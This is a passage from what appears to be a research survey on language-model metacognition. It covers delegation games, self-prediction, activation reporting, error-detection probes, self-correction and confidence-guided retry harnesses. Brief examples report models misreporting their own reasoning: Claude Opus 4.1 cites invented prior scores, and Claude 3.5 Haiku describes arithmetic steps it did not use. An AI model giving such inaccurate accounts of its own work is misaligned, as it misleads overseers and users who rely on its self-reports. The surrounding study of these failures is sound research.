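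Ackerman also considered a mechanical explanation for the effect. In the ordinary game, the model's next token can be either an answer or the decision to delegate. If no answer has a high probability, the model may delegate simply because no answer token is more probable. In a stricter version, the model first produced only a token for "answer" or "delegate", and saw the question again if it chose to answer. The effect became smaller, but most of the retested models still showed it.

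The models' delegation decisions were more informative than what they said. When Ackerman asked directly for confidence ratings, the ratings usually tracked the model's uncertainty less closely than the decisions did, and tracked surface cues more closely. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its decisions by comparing its score on the earlier questions with the teammate's, but the prompt had not given it a score, and it claimed 22% in one explanation and 64% in another.

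### Can a model predict its own answer?

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer, rather than whether it can tell that it knows something, as in the Delegate Game. The model sees a question from the earlier test, is told (sometimes falsely) that its previous answer was wrong, and must choose a different one. The prompt doesn't show the previous answer, so to succeed, the model has to work out what it would normally answer and then avoid it.

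Models also change their answers just because the wording of a prompt changes. Ackerman measured this with a neutral version, in which the prompt says that the model's earlier response was lost in transmission and asks it to choose again. The score is the increase in changed answers over the neutral version, divided by the largest possible increase. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, its score is 30/80, or about 0.38.

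Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. In the multiple-choice versions, picking one of the four options at random would have changed the answer 75% of the time, and every model changed its answer much less often than that. Models were also more likely to change answers they had initially been unsure of. So for most models, the instruction only partly overcame a strong preference for an answer.

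A model might change its answers more often without predicting them, so Ackerman tested three other explanations on the multiple-choice questions:

- If models guessed at random, they would do no better than chance on questions they had originally got wrong. All the models with raised change rates did better than that.
- If they picked implausible options, they would not favor the option that had originally been their second choice. Most did favor it, but a few did not.
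- If they added noise to their choices, their answer probabilities would be more spread out in the game. For several models, they were.

Of the twelve models in this analysis, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every test on both sets of questions. They were not the same group as the models that did best in the Delegate Game, and Ackerman concludes that predicting one's answer is a separate ability from judging one's confidence, and a rarer one. The Delegate Game is closer to strategy choice, because a model can decide to use a calculator without knowing what number it would otherwise have given.

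### Reporting internal activations

A model might also have information about how it is working on a problem, but its reports can be unreliable. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found that the model used several mechanisms, including one for sums near 92. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described steps it had not used.

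Ji-An and colleagues measured such reports with a method borrowed from neurofeedback, in which people see a live reading of their own brain activity. They chose a direction in the model's activations, meaning a weighted combination of the numbers inside the network. They then showed the model a series of sentences describing moral or immoral behavior, each labeled 0 or 1 according to where its activations fell along that direction. The model then saw a new sentence and had to predict its label.

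Llama-3.1-8B got better at reporting its activations along a given direction when it was given more examples. It did best when the direction separated moral from immoral sentences, and less well on directions without a clear meaning, especially those along which its activations varied little. It still performed significantly worse than an ideal observer with full access to the activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of what happens inside them.

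The best result is also the easiest to explain without monitoring, because anyone who reads the sentences can see that the labels follow morality and can label the next one accordingly. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard called privileged access, which requires the model to be able to use information from its internal states that an outside observer could not recover from its input and output.

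Work by Song and colleagues on sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, illustrates the need for this standard. Models appeared able to report their own temperature, but when asked for a "crazy" sentence, they generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was. A different model that read the same text could guess the temperature just as well.

The experiment in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* partly answers this objection, because the models' reports changed when researchers altered the activations but not the text. The evidence that models can deliberately control their activations is weaker. Ji-An and colleagues had reported such control, but a model could succeed in one of their tasks just by writing a more moral sentence. Aoki and colleagues removed this option by making four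 models repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score calculated from their activations. The effects were small and inconsistent. On one set of sentences, activations became more positive whether the score rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or was random. A follow-up, *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), distinguishes between choosing sentences through internal access and choosing them from clues in the conversation, and reports limited control.

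In concept injection, another type of experiment, a researcher adds the activation pattern for a concept to a model that is working on unrelated text, then asks whether it notices anything. The text contains no clue to the concept, so an outside reader could not guess it. Aoki and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey as evidence that models can report such concepts. Critics object that the added activations may simply make words related to the concept more likely, or disturb the model enough that it says "yes" to many questions. Ackerman describes the ability found in this work as limited and context-dependent. Even a model that reliably noticed an injected concept might be unable to tell whether its solution to a math problem was about to fail.

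### When a surface cue is enough

Cues in the question can also improve a model's choice, as the earlier example of counting digits shows. But the model doesn't need to assess these cues itself. An outside classifier could learn from the model's record which ones predict failure, and check for them before the model starts work. It could also avoid some of the model's mistakes. For instance, a classifier trained on the results of Ackerman's solo test would learn that several models were better than average at questions with numerical answers, and would delegate those questions less often than the models did.

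Such a classifier would probably work best on familiar kinds of problem. The findings of Yax and colleagues suggest that a signal carries over better to new kinds of problem if it reflects how settled an answer is. But a harness can often get that signal too, by reading token probabilities or comparing repeated samples. Asking the model for its opinion is therefore most useful when the harness can't get these signals, or when the opinion adds information to them.

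## How well models notice that their reasoning has failed

Recovering from a mistake can require detecting that something is wrong, locating the error and repairing it. In the multiplication example, the model detected a possible dropped carry but never located it or confirmed that there was one. It didn't need to, because it abandoned the digits and used code. Detection alone is enough when a model switches methods or starts again. Locating and repairing an error matter more when most of the work is worth keeping, as in a long proof with one bad step.

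### Detecting wrong answers partway through

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long chains of reasoning, called traces, before they answer. Within a trace, the model often reaches an answer, checks it and then reaches another. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's activations indicate which of these intermediate answers are right.

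They collected traces from six open models on three sets of math problems and one set of logic puzzles. They split each trace into paragraphs and started a new segment wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the answer from each segment that had one and checked it against the correct answer. They merged segments without an answer into the nearest segment that had one, so every segment contained an answer labeled right or wrong.

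They took the last-layer activations at each segment's final token and trained a probe, a very small neural network, to predict the segment's label from them. Most intermediate answers were right, so they weighted the training data to stop the probe from doing well by always predicting success. In many cases a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the activations, was good enough.

Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.7 when they tested each probe on new problems from the set it was trained on. The best probes exceeded 0.9, although one result in their own table, for logic puzzles, is 0.67. The probes were also well calibrated, with an ECE of at most 0.10 in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and problem set. They did less well on unfamiliar problems, as the AUROCs for one model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, show:

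| Probe trained on | School math (GSM8K) | Harder math (MATH) | Competition math (AIME) | Logic puzzles (KnowLogic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Harder math | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probe trained on school math was close to chance on logic puzzles. But even the probe trained on logic puzzles scored only 0.67 on them, so poor transfer explains only part of the school-math probe's low score. Calibration worsened more than discrimination on harder problems. On competition math, all three probes had an ECE between 0.25 and 0.31, so a harness that relied on their scores would get very inaccurate estimates of the risk of error.

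A harness could use a probe to stop a model from checking an answer that is already right. To test this, Zhang and colleagues cut R1-Distill-Llama-8B's traces on MATH at the first intermediate answer with a probe score above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, this saved 19% of the tokens and left accuracy unchanged at 88.6%. With a threshold of 0.85, it saved 24% and lowered accuracy to 88.2%, a difference of about two problems in the test set. At a similar number of tokens, cutting every trace after a fixed number of answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe.

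### Does the model use this information?

Like Sun and colleagues' probe, this one shows that the activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues argue that the models largely fail to use it, because they often keep checking an answer after the probe has given it a high probability of being right.

The activations may also add little to what an outside reader could learn from the trace. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a similar probe on the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. They compared it with a classifier that used only eleven features of the written trace, such as sentence length and how often the model checked its work or backtracked. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models, while the text classifier's was 0.78 for the smaller model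 and 0.77 for the larger. The difference was statistically reliable but smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had required in advance.

Changing a model's activations tests more directly whether a signal affects its reasoning. Subhnil and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues pushed the activations of two models along the direction that a correctness probe had found. This did not consistently improve accuracy. The signal may therefore help predict whether an answer is correct without causing it to be correct.

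### Locating the step that went wrong

A wrong final answer doesn't show where the reasoning failed or whether another attempt would help. To find out, Subhnil and colleagues had the model continue each failed trace from many different points, usually eight or sixteen times per point. They considered a trace lost from a given point if at most 10% of the continuations reached the right answer at that point and at each later point they tested.

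This procedure separates three kinds of failure. In some traces, the model almost never reaches the right answer even from the start, which suggests that the problem is beyond its ability. In others, it can still recover until a particular step, such as one with a sign error. The rest are near misses, in which the model could have recovered at any point but still answered wrongly. Another attempt may well succeed after a near miss, but a problem beyond the model's ability calls for a different method or for declining to answer.

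The correctness probe was worst at detecting failures that another attempt from the same point would not fix. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rated the answer as more likely right than wrong in 80% of traces that were lost from the start and 81% of those ruined by a single step, but in only 47% of near misses. This is consistent with Yax and colleagues' finding that models can be highly confident in errors they make almost every time. But the pattern depends partly on the probe's training. A probe trained instead on how often continuations succeeded gave lower scores to traces ruined by a single step than to near misses.

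Finding the step that ruined the reasoning was harder still. Such steps typically come 70% to 75% of the way through a trace, so Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that always guesses the same relative position. For the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find the step came within two steps of it in 46.3% of traces, compared with 46.9% for the rule, and it did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points, but only under one of two training settings. For the larger model, the researchers tested only a probe trained on continuation success, which did worse than the rule.

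The labels were noisy because they came from few continuations. Two rounds of labeling disagreed about the kind of failure in about a tenth of the traces checked, so a better probe may still be possible. A search that used the continuations came within two steps of the labeled step in 80.4% of cases, but it relied on the same success rates that had defined that step. It also needs the correct answer to decide which continuations succeeded, and a model in use doesn't have that answer.

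### Correcting an answer without feedback

Intrinsic self-correction is when a model reviews and revises its own answer without outside help. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models struggled to correct their reasoning this way and that their accuracy often fell. Some earlier successes had depended on outside feedback, and *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that improvement with such feedback doesn't show that a model can find its own mistakes. The paper also argues that the effect of self-correction varies from task to task.

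When a model revises its answers, it can spoil right ones as well as repair wrong ones. A model that starts with 74% accuracy and spoils 5% of its right answers has to repair about 14% of its wrong ones to break even. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports one case in which revision raised a reasoning model's accuracy. Phi-4-reasoning went from 74.00% to 78.32% on a test about inferring causes from correlations, though the paper does not present this as a statistically established gain.

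A model may also fail to correct an error in its own reply that it could recognize elsewhere. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In one example, the model explained that 1 + 1 is 2 when the user claimed it was 3, but ended its own reply without correcting the same claim there.

Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

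blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is in its own reply rather than in a user's message. For example, a drop from 80% to 20% on the same errors is a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

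In reasoning models, the blind spot was small or negative. Qwen3-14B can run with or without long reasoning, using the same weights. Its average accuracy after errors in its own reply was 11.7% without reasoning and 84.3% with it. With reasoning off, adding "Wait" after the error raised accuracy to 86.8%. Across the 14 models, adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. A typical example in the ordinary instruction data Tsui examined contains no expressions such as "wait" or "hold on", while a typical example in two large reasoning datasets contains 30 or more. The models may therefore have learned to correct other people's mistakes but not to stop and correct their own.

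A harness could add "Wait" to every answer, but Tsui's results don't show whether this would help overall. Every question in the main tests came with an error, so the tests couldn't measure how often adding "Wait" makes a model abandon a right answer.

The planted errors may also be easier to catch than a model's own. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's text. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They had the knowledge to catch those, but they missed the rest both times, perhaps because they didn't know enough to recognize them.

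### What "wait" means in a trace

Reasoning models write "wait" and "let me check" without being prompted to, and researchers often count such phrases to measure how many times a model reflects on its work. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) used this method on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and found that "wait" accounted for about 97.2% of the reflections it identified. But a model can write "wait" without having detected an error.

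In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what reflection achieves by tracking the answers in reasoning traces. They used a language model to find every point where a trace reached a possible answer, then checked whether the text that followed changed it. They studied 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, on five sets of math problems.

More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These percentages alone don't show that the models are bad at detecting errors, because a check should confirm an answer that is already right. The effect on accuracy is more informative. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they presumably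 had more errors to find.

Reflection may help models more during training than when they answer questions. Kang and colleagues trained two models on reasoning traces with different amounts of reflection. Training on traces with six successive answers made the models about 4 percentage points more accurate than training on traces with one. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections.

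These results don't cover errors that a model catches before it reaches an answer, like the possible dropped carry in the multiplication example. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates uses of "wait" that come before the probability of the answer jumps from those that come after. Before the jump, the model usually says "wait" when it starts to reconsider its reasoning, and after the jump it generally says it when rechecking or summarizing a solution it has already reached.

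*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models rarely change approach partway through their reasoning, and that traces in which they do are generally less accurate. This might be partly because models change approach more often when a problem is too hard for them. Even so, a harness that treated every "wait" in a trace as a detected error would often be wrong. Checking whether the answer changed would be more informative.

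### Prompts that ask a model to monitor itself

In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) tried to improve self-correction with prompts that tell a model to plan its approach, check for errors as it works, and review the result. They based the prompts on the psychologist Ann Brown's account of how people regulate their thinking. Volunteers compared reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B without knowing which prompt had produced them, and recorded what happened after each initial error.

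| | Structured prompt | All other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with an initial error | 24 | 43 |
| Model clearly acknowledged uncertainty | 15 (62.5%) | 22 (51.2%) |
| Model identified the exact flaw | 14 (58.3%) | 12 (27.9%) |
| Model attempted a fix | 13 (54.2%) | 20 (46.5%) |
| Model improved its answer | 12 (50.0%) | 7 (16.3%) |

With the other prompts, the model showed awareness of a possible error about half the time but usually failed to identify the flaw. The structured prompt affected awareness only slightly and diagnosis much more. Elenjical and colleagues' main result is that the model improved its answer three times as often with the structured prompt.

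The threefold increase is based on only 12 successes with the structured prompt and 7 with the others. The comparison also includes a prompt that asked for a direct answer, and the model corrected only 1 of 20 errors with it. When asked to reason step by step, the model corrected 3 of 12, half the structured prompt's success rate. With so few errors, that difference could easily be due to chance.

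Better self-correction also did not raise accuracy much. On the GSM8K set of school math problems, Qwen3-8B scored 91.65% with the structured prompt and 91.72% with the direct one. The older Llama-3-8B, which has no reasoning training, fell from 80.71% with the direct prompt to 69.55% with the structured one. On a test of finding and correcting errors, the structured prompt raised Llama's score from 52.91% to 68.14%, but simply asking the model to reason step by step raised the score to 75.02%.

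### Judging finished work on long tasks

In a long task, a model may take dozens of actions before it has a result to assess. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied this with 100 software tasks that required changes to existing code. The models worked as agents, in a harness that let them repeatedly search files, edit code and run commands. After each attempt, a second agent running on the same model read the proposed change and estimated the probability that it worked.

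| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Recalibration could correct the average, but these estimates also barely separated successes from failures, with AUROCs of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. The same models' estimates from before any work began had slightly higher AUROCs, but the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change may distract the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, a reviewer that could see the existing code but not a proposed change gave a task a 45% chance of success, because the model might not know the exact name of a browser setting. A reviewer that saw the finished change gave it an 82% chance, but the change failed.

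Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. In one task, the ordinary reviewer gave an unsuccessful one-line change an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave the change a 25% chance. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount for successes and failures, so it didn't make the model better at recognizing failure. For the other two models, estimates fell more for failures, but the study was too small to establish that the difference was real.

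Self-preference alone can't explain the models' overconfidence, because both were also overconfident about each other's work. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own changes higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's changes higher than its own.

### Why a failed test is different

The reviewers in this study could read the code but not run it, so they had no test results. When a model rereads its own work, it uses the same weights that produced the mistake, so if it misunderstood the task or misremembered a function, it is likely to do so again. Running the code produces information that doesn't depend on the model's beliefs about it.

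Suppose 27% of a model's changes work, as with Claude Opus 4.5. A reviewer approves 80% of the working changes and 70% of the broken ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.55, the same as Claude's. An approved change then has about a 30% chance of working, only slightly above the original 27%. Suppose instead that the harness runs tests that all of the working changes and 10% of the broken ones pass. A change that passes these tests has a 79% chance of working.

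A failed test can also help the model locate an error, because it usually shows which input produced the wrong result. A reviewer's low confidence doesn't show where the error is. The model still has to fix the error, but it can run the test again afterwards.

Tests can miss errors too, especially tests the model writes itself. A model that has misunderstood what a program should do may write tests that check for the wrong behavior. In the multiplication example, the Python interpreter would catch a dropped carry, but it would return the wrong product if the model typed 92,086 instead of 92,068.

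## When to stop, continue or try again

A model that has low confidence in its answer can keep working on it, start again or give the answer anyway, but models don't reliably adjust their effort to their confidence. Cao and colleagues asked nine models to rate their confidence before and after answering 100 problems, then compared how long each model reasoned at low, medium and high confidence. Accuracy generally rose with confidence, but reasoning length followed no common pattern. Anthropic's Claude models often wrote less when they were more confident, while several open-weight models wrote more. Cao and colleagues conclude that models report doubt without using it to control their reasoning.

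This conclusion fits the open-weight models better than the Claude models, which seem to save some effort on problems they find easy. Length is also an ambiguous measure of control, because a model with almost no chance of solving a problem should give up early. The best amount of effort may therefore be highest at medium confidence.

### The metacognitive harness

Cao and colleagues built a harness that makes the decision for the model. It handles each problem in five steps:

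1. **Pre-attempt confidence.** The model rates its chance of success between 0 and 1 and gives a short reason.
2. **Attempt.** The model sees its rating and reason, works through the problem and gives an answer.
3. **Post-attempt confidence.** In the same reply, the model rates its answer, again with a reason.
4. **Decision.** A small classifier uses the two ratings to decide whether to trust the answer. If it doesn't, the harness asks for another attempt, up to a total of four.
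5. **Selection.** If there are several attempts, a fresh instance of the model reads them in random order and picks one by number. It can't write a new answer.

The classifier is a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between right and wrong answers. The researchers fit it separately for each model, using 100 problems that have known answers and don't appear in the main tests, so it can correct for a model that always gives high ratings.

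Before a retry, the harness shows the model its earlier answers, confidence ratings and reasons for doubt, and tells it to try a different method. The harness leaves out the earlier reasoning, since rereading it might lead the model to repeat the same mistake. The instance that selects the final answer gets the reasoning but not the confidence ratings.

One question was in which present-day Vietnamese province the Ming general Mu Sheng suffered his first major defeat. The model rated its confidence at 0.30 before the attempt and 0.18 after it. The harness used all four attempts. Each gave a different province, so a majority vote would have tied, but the final selection was the right one, Nam Dinh.

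On an easy programming problem, the model's confidence was also 0.30 before the attempt, but it rose to 0.99 after the model wrote a short program and checked it against the examples. The harness accepted the program, which was correct. A rule based only on the first confidence score might have led to more attempts.

The harness therefore decides whether to try again, but the model chooses the final answer if there is more than one attempt.

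### What the harness achieved

In their main experiment, Cao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its weights unchanged, on 1,859 questions from three tests: HLE-Verified (expert-level academic questions), LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) and R-Bench-V (questions about images). They compared the harness with a single attempt and four other ways of using extra computation.

| Method | Accuracy | Oracle accuracy | Attempts per question | Cost per question |
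|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3% | – | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Model criticizes and revises its answer | 52.4% | 56.6% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Harness adds "Wait" to extend the reasoning | 51.5% | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Four attempts, separate scoring model selects | 49.8% | 60.5% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, language model aggregates | 53.7% | 60.5% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Metacognitive harness | 56.9% | 62.2% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

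The harness was 8.6 percentage points more accurate than a single attempt, a difference of about 160 questions, far too many to be due to chance. It was also 3.2 points more accurate than four attempts with an aggregator, a language model that reads all four and gives a final answer, and it cost a little over half as much. Higher oracle accuracy, the share of questions that at least one attempt gets right, accounts for 1.7 points of this lead. The rest comes from losing fewer right answers in the final choice. If the harness stops after a correct first attempt, it can't replace that answer with a wrong one.

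The harness answered about 60 more questions correctly than the aggregator, but its lead was uneven. About 37 of those questions were about images, while on programming the lead was three or four questions (84.3% against 83.4%).

Adding "Wait" raised accuracy by 3.2 points on questions that, unlike those in Tsui's tests, had no planted error. It seems to have helped overall in this experiment, although it cost more than twice as much as a single attempt.

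The harness helped most on problems where the model's confidence in its first answer was low, raising accuracy from 0.16 to 0.42. Accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.55 on medium-confidence problems and fell slightly, from 0.67 to 0.64, on high-confidence ones. The harness also used more attempts when confidence was lower.

### Did the confidence ratings cause the gain?

We would expect this pattern whether or not the ratings directed effort to the right problems, because even retries chosen without ratings would tend to help most on problems with low initial accuracy, where there are more wrong answers to replace. To test whether the ratings matter, we need to compare the harness with one that makes the same number of retries on randomly chosen problems.

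Cao and colleagues made this comparison in an ablation study, in which they removed or replaced one part of the harness at a time. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 questions sampled from the three tests.

| Version | Accuracy | Attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 44.0% | 1.00 |
| Full harness | 47.0% | 2.58 |
| Random retries with the same budget | 45.7% | 2.58 |
| Post-attempt confidence only | 45.0% | 2.83 |
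| Pre-attempt confidence only | 42.0% | 3.06 |
| Hand-written rule instead of the classifier | 42.0% | 2.40 |
| Retries without any history | 45.0% | 4.00 |
| Retries that show all earlier reasoning | 40.0% | 3.09 |

The full harness scored highest, but it beat random retries by only 1.3 questions (1.3 percentage points), and the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from 37% to 57%. The ablation therefore doesn't establish that the confidence ratings caused any of the gain, although Cao and colleagues interpret the results as showing that every part contributes.

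Testing every version on the same questions makes the ablation more sensitive than the wide interval suggests, but it is still too small to confirm even the overall benefit that the main experiment found. The full harness got three more questions right than a single attempt. Even if it corrected three wrong answers and spoiled no right ones, a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance a quarter of the time, as often as three tossed coins all land the same way up.

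Researchers would need many more questions to detect a difference of 1.3 points. If the two versions' results differed on a tenth of the questions, it would take about 2,400 questions for the difference to reach two standard errors. Repeating the random-retry comparison on all 1,859 questions would still be informative, because the ratings may matter more on the full tests than on this sample.

The main experiment can't settle the matter either, because the harness differs from the other methods in several ways. It shows the model its earlier answers and doubts, prompts it to try a different approach, and uses its own procedure to select an answer. Any of these differences might have produced the harness's lead over the aggregator.

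The HLE-Verified results also suggest that well-chosen retries may not fully explain the harness's gains. The harness averaged only 1.4 attempts per question, or about 40 retries per 100 questions. Its oracle accuracy was 64%, compared with 48% accuracy for a single attempt. If its first attempts were no better than ordinary ones, at least 16 of those 40 retries must have solved a problem that the first attempt did not. When the model made three extra attempts at every question, or 300 per 100 questions, oracle accuracy was only 63%. Either the harness chose its retries extremely well, or its first attempts were already better, perhaps because rating its confidence changed how the model approached the problem.

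There is better evidence that the ratings help the harness stop at the right time. In the ablation, when the full harness stopped after one attempt, its answer was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when stopping was random. Better stopping raises accuracy at a fixed budget only if the saved attempts produce right answers to other questions. Four attempts produced no right answer for 47 of the 100 questions, so many of the saved attempts may have gone to questions the model couldn't answer.

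### Which models can use it?

Before using the harness, Cao and colleagues tested the discrimination and calibration of each model's confidence before an attempt, its confidence after it, and the classifier's combination of the two. Of the nine models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all six tests.

Most of the failures were in calibration. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.82 before the attempt and 0.74 after), but its stated confidence was far from its actual accuracy (ECE 0.47 before and 0.53 after). Gemma 4 was the only model that also failed a discrimination test outright, with a pre-attempt AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance.

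Poor calibration of the raw ratings doesn't necessarily rule out a model, because the harness uses the classifier's output, not the raw ratings. After the classifier combined and recalibrated Gemini's ratings, their AUROC was 0.83 and their ECE was just within the limit of 0.15. Sonnet's combined AUROC was lower, at 0.76. Eight of the nine models passed both tests of the combined score. Claude Opus 4.6 missed only the calibration limit, with an ECE of 0.19.

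The combined scores may be somewhat too high, because for each model the researchers tried 134 versions of the classifier and kept the one that did best in cross-validation on the same 100 problems. Trinity solved only 4 of those problems, so its classifier had very few correct answers to learn from. Cao and colleagues ran the complete harness only on Sonnet, but they suggest that Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro might also benefit.

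### Why confidence may not pick the best attempt

Confidence may help identify answers that need more work, but it may be less useful for choosing the best of several attempts at one problem, because a model's ratings vary much less between those attempts than between problems. Cao and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.270 across problems, compared with a median of 0.048 across attempts at the same problem.

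Suppose a model rates four attempts at a hard problem at 0.40, 0.42, 0.45 and 0.47, and an attempt at an easier problem at 0.90. The ratings clearly show which problem needs more work, but they are little help in choosing which of the four attempts to keep. This may be because a rating depends largely on features that all attempts at a problem share, such as the topic and how familiar the question looks.

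A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence scores will help to choose between attempts at a question. When researchers calculate AUROC from one answer per question, they only compare answers to different questions. A model could give every attempt at an easy question a confidence of 0.9 and every attempt at a hard one 0.3. Its AUROC could be high even though these scores can't distinguish a right attempt from a wrong one at the same question.

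Even tiny differences in ratings would help if right attempts consistently scored higher, so the small spread doesn't prove that ratings are useless for this purpose. The harness may also have made the ratings more alike, because the model sees its earlier ratings before each retry. In the ablation, choosing the highest-rated of four attempts gave 44.0% accuracy, the same as a single attempt. This is consistent with the explanation, but it comes from the same 100 questions.

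### Voting weighted by token probabilities

Token probabilities can provide a confidence score that varies more between attempts. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang et al., 2025) used such a score to improve majority voting, in which a program samples many reasoning traces and picks the most common answer. The paper's method, DeepConf, calculates the score without asking the model how confident it is.

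For each token, DeepConf takes the k most probable candidates and calculates:

token confidence = −(1/k) × (log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₖ)

The score is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because the logarithms of the others' very low probabilities are large negative numbers. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give a score of 2.31, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.80. DeepConf averages these scores over part of the trace, such as the last 2,048 tokens or the stretches where confidence was lowest. Averaging over the whole trace could hide a short drop in confidence.

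The program can then give more weight to votes from confident traces, discard the least confident traces, or do both. Fu and colleagues tested these options on competition math and graduate-level science questions, with 512 traces per problem. Weighting votes by average confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points in any of 14 combinations of model and test. Small differences in weight rarely overturn a clear majority. If 300 traces with an average weight of 10 give the same answer, the other 212 could outvote them only by all agreeing on another answer and having an average weight above 14.

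Discarding traces had a much larger effect. When the program kept only the 10% of traces with the most confident endings, accuracy rose in 11 of the 14 combinations and fell in three. The largest gain was for DeepSeek-8B on the HMMT 2025 math competition, from 69.6% to 83.9%. On the same competition, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to overconfidence on problems the model gets wrong. Keeping 90% of the traces was safer but usually changed accuracy little.

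The competition has only 30 problems, so even the largest gain is about four problems. The researchers averaged each result over 64 runs, but every run used the same problems, so the averages can't show how well the method would work on others.

DeepConf can also stop a trace before it finishes. It first generates 16 complete traces to set a threshold, then abandons any new trace whose recent confidence falls below it. It stops sampling altogether once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. With the stricter threshold, DeepConf used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than generating 512 full traces, and accuracy usually stayed the same or rose. The savings are large because 512 full traces take so many tokens. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, DeepSeek-8B still used about 4 million tokens per problem with DeepConf.

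*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) tested the same kind of filtering on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 128 traces per question, and found almost no benefit. Keeping 90% of the traces changed accuracy by no more than 0.4 points on any of three tests. Keeping 10% lowered accuracy on all three, from 81.7% to 74.7% on general science questions. Liu and colleagues point out that 10% of 128 traces leaves only about 13 votes, compared with 51 in the original experiments.

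They then trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to predict whether a trace was right from its sequence of token-confidence scores alone, without the question or the words of the reasoning. It separated right traces from wrong ones better than DeepConf's averages did. But better scores for individual traces change the result only when they change which answer wins the vote, and weighting the votes by NeuralConf's scores gained at most about two questions out of 300 on each test.

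In all these voting methods, the model produces the traces and their token probabilities, and an outside program decides which traces count and when to stop. DeepConf mostly uses fixed rules, while NeuralConf learns its weights from traces with known answers.

### A trained controller

A separate model can also make the choice by reading the reasoning itself. Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, trained a controller with 4 billion parameters to guide a larger reasoning model whose weights stayed unchanged. After the first stretch of reasoning, the controller steps in at the ends of paragraphs and picks one of four actions:

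- **Continue:** add nothing.
- **Fast think:** ask for only the essential steps, without repetition.
- **Skip think:** ask the model to move to the answer with as little further reasoning as possible.
- **Stop think:** state that the reasoning is sufficient and ask for a conclusion.

Every action except "continue" adds a sentence to the reasoner's context. The controller doesn't need access to activations, unlike the probe described in the previous section, which cut traces short.

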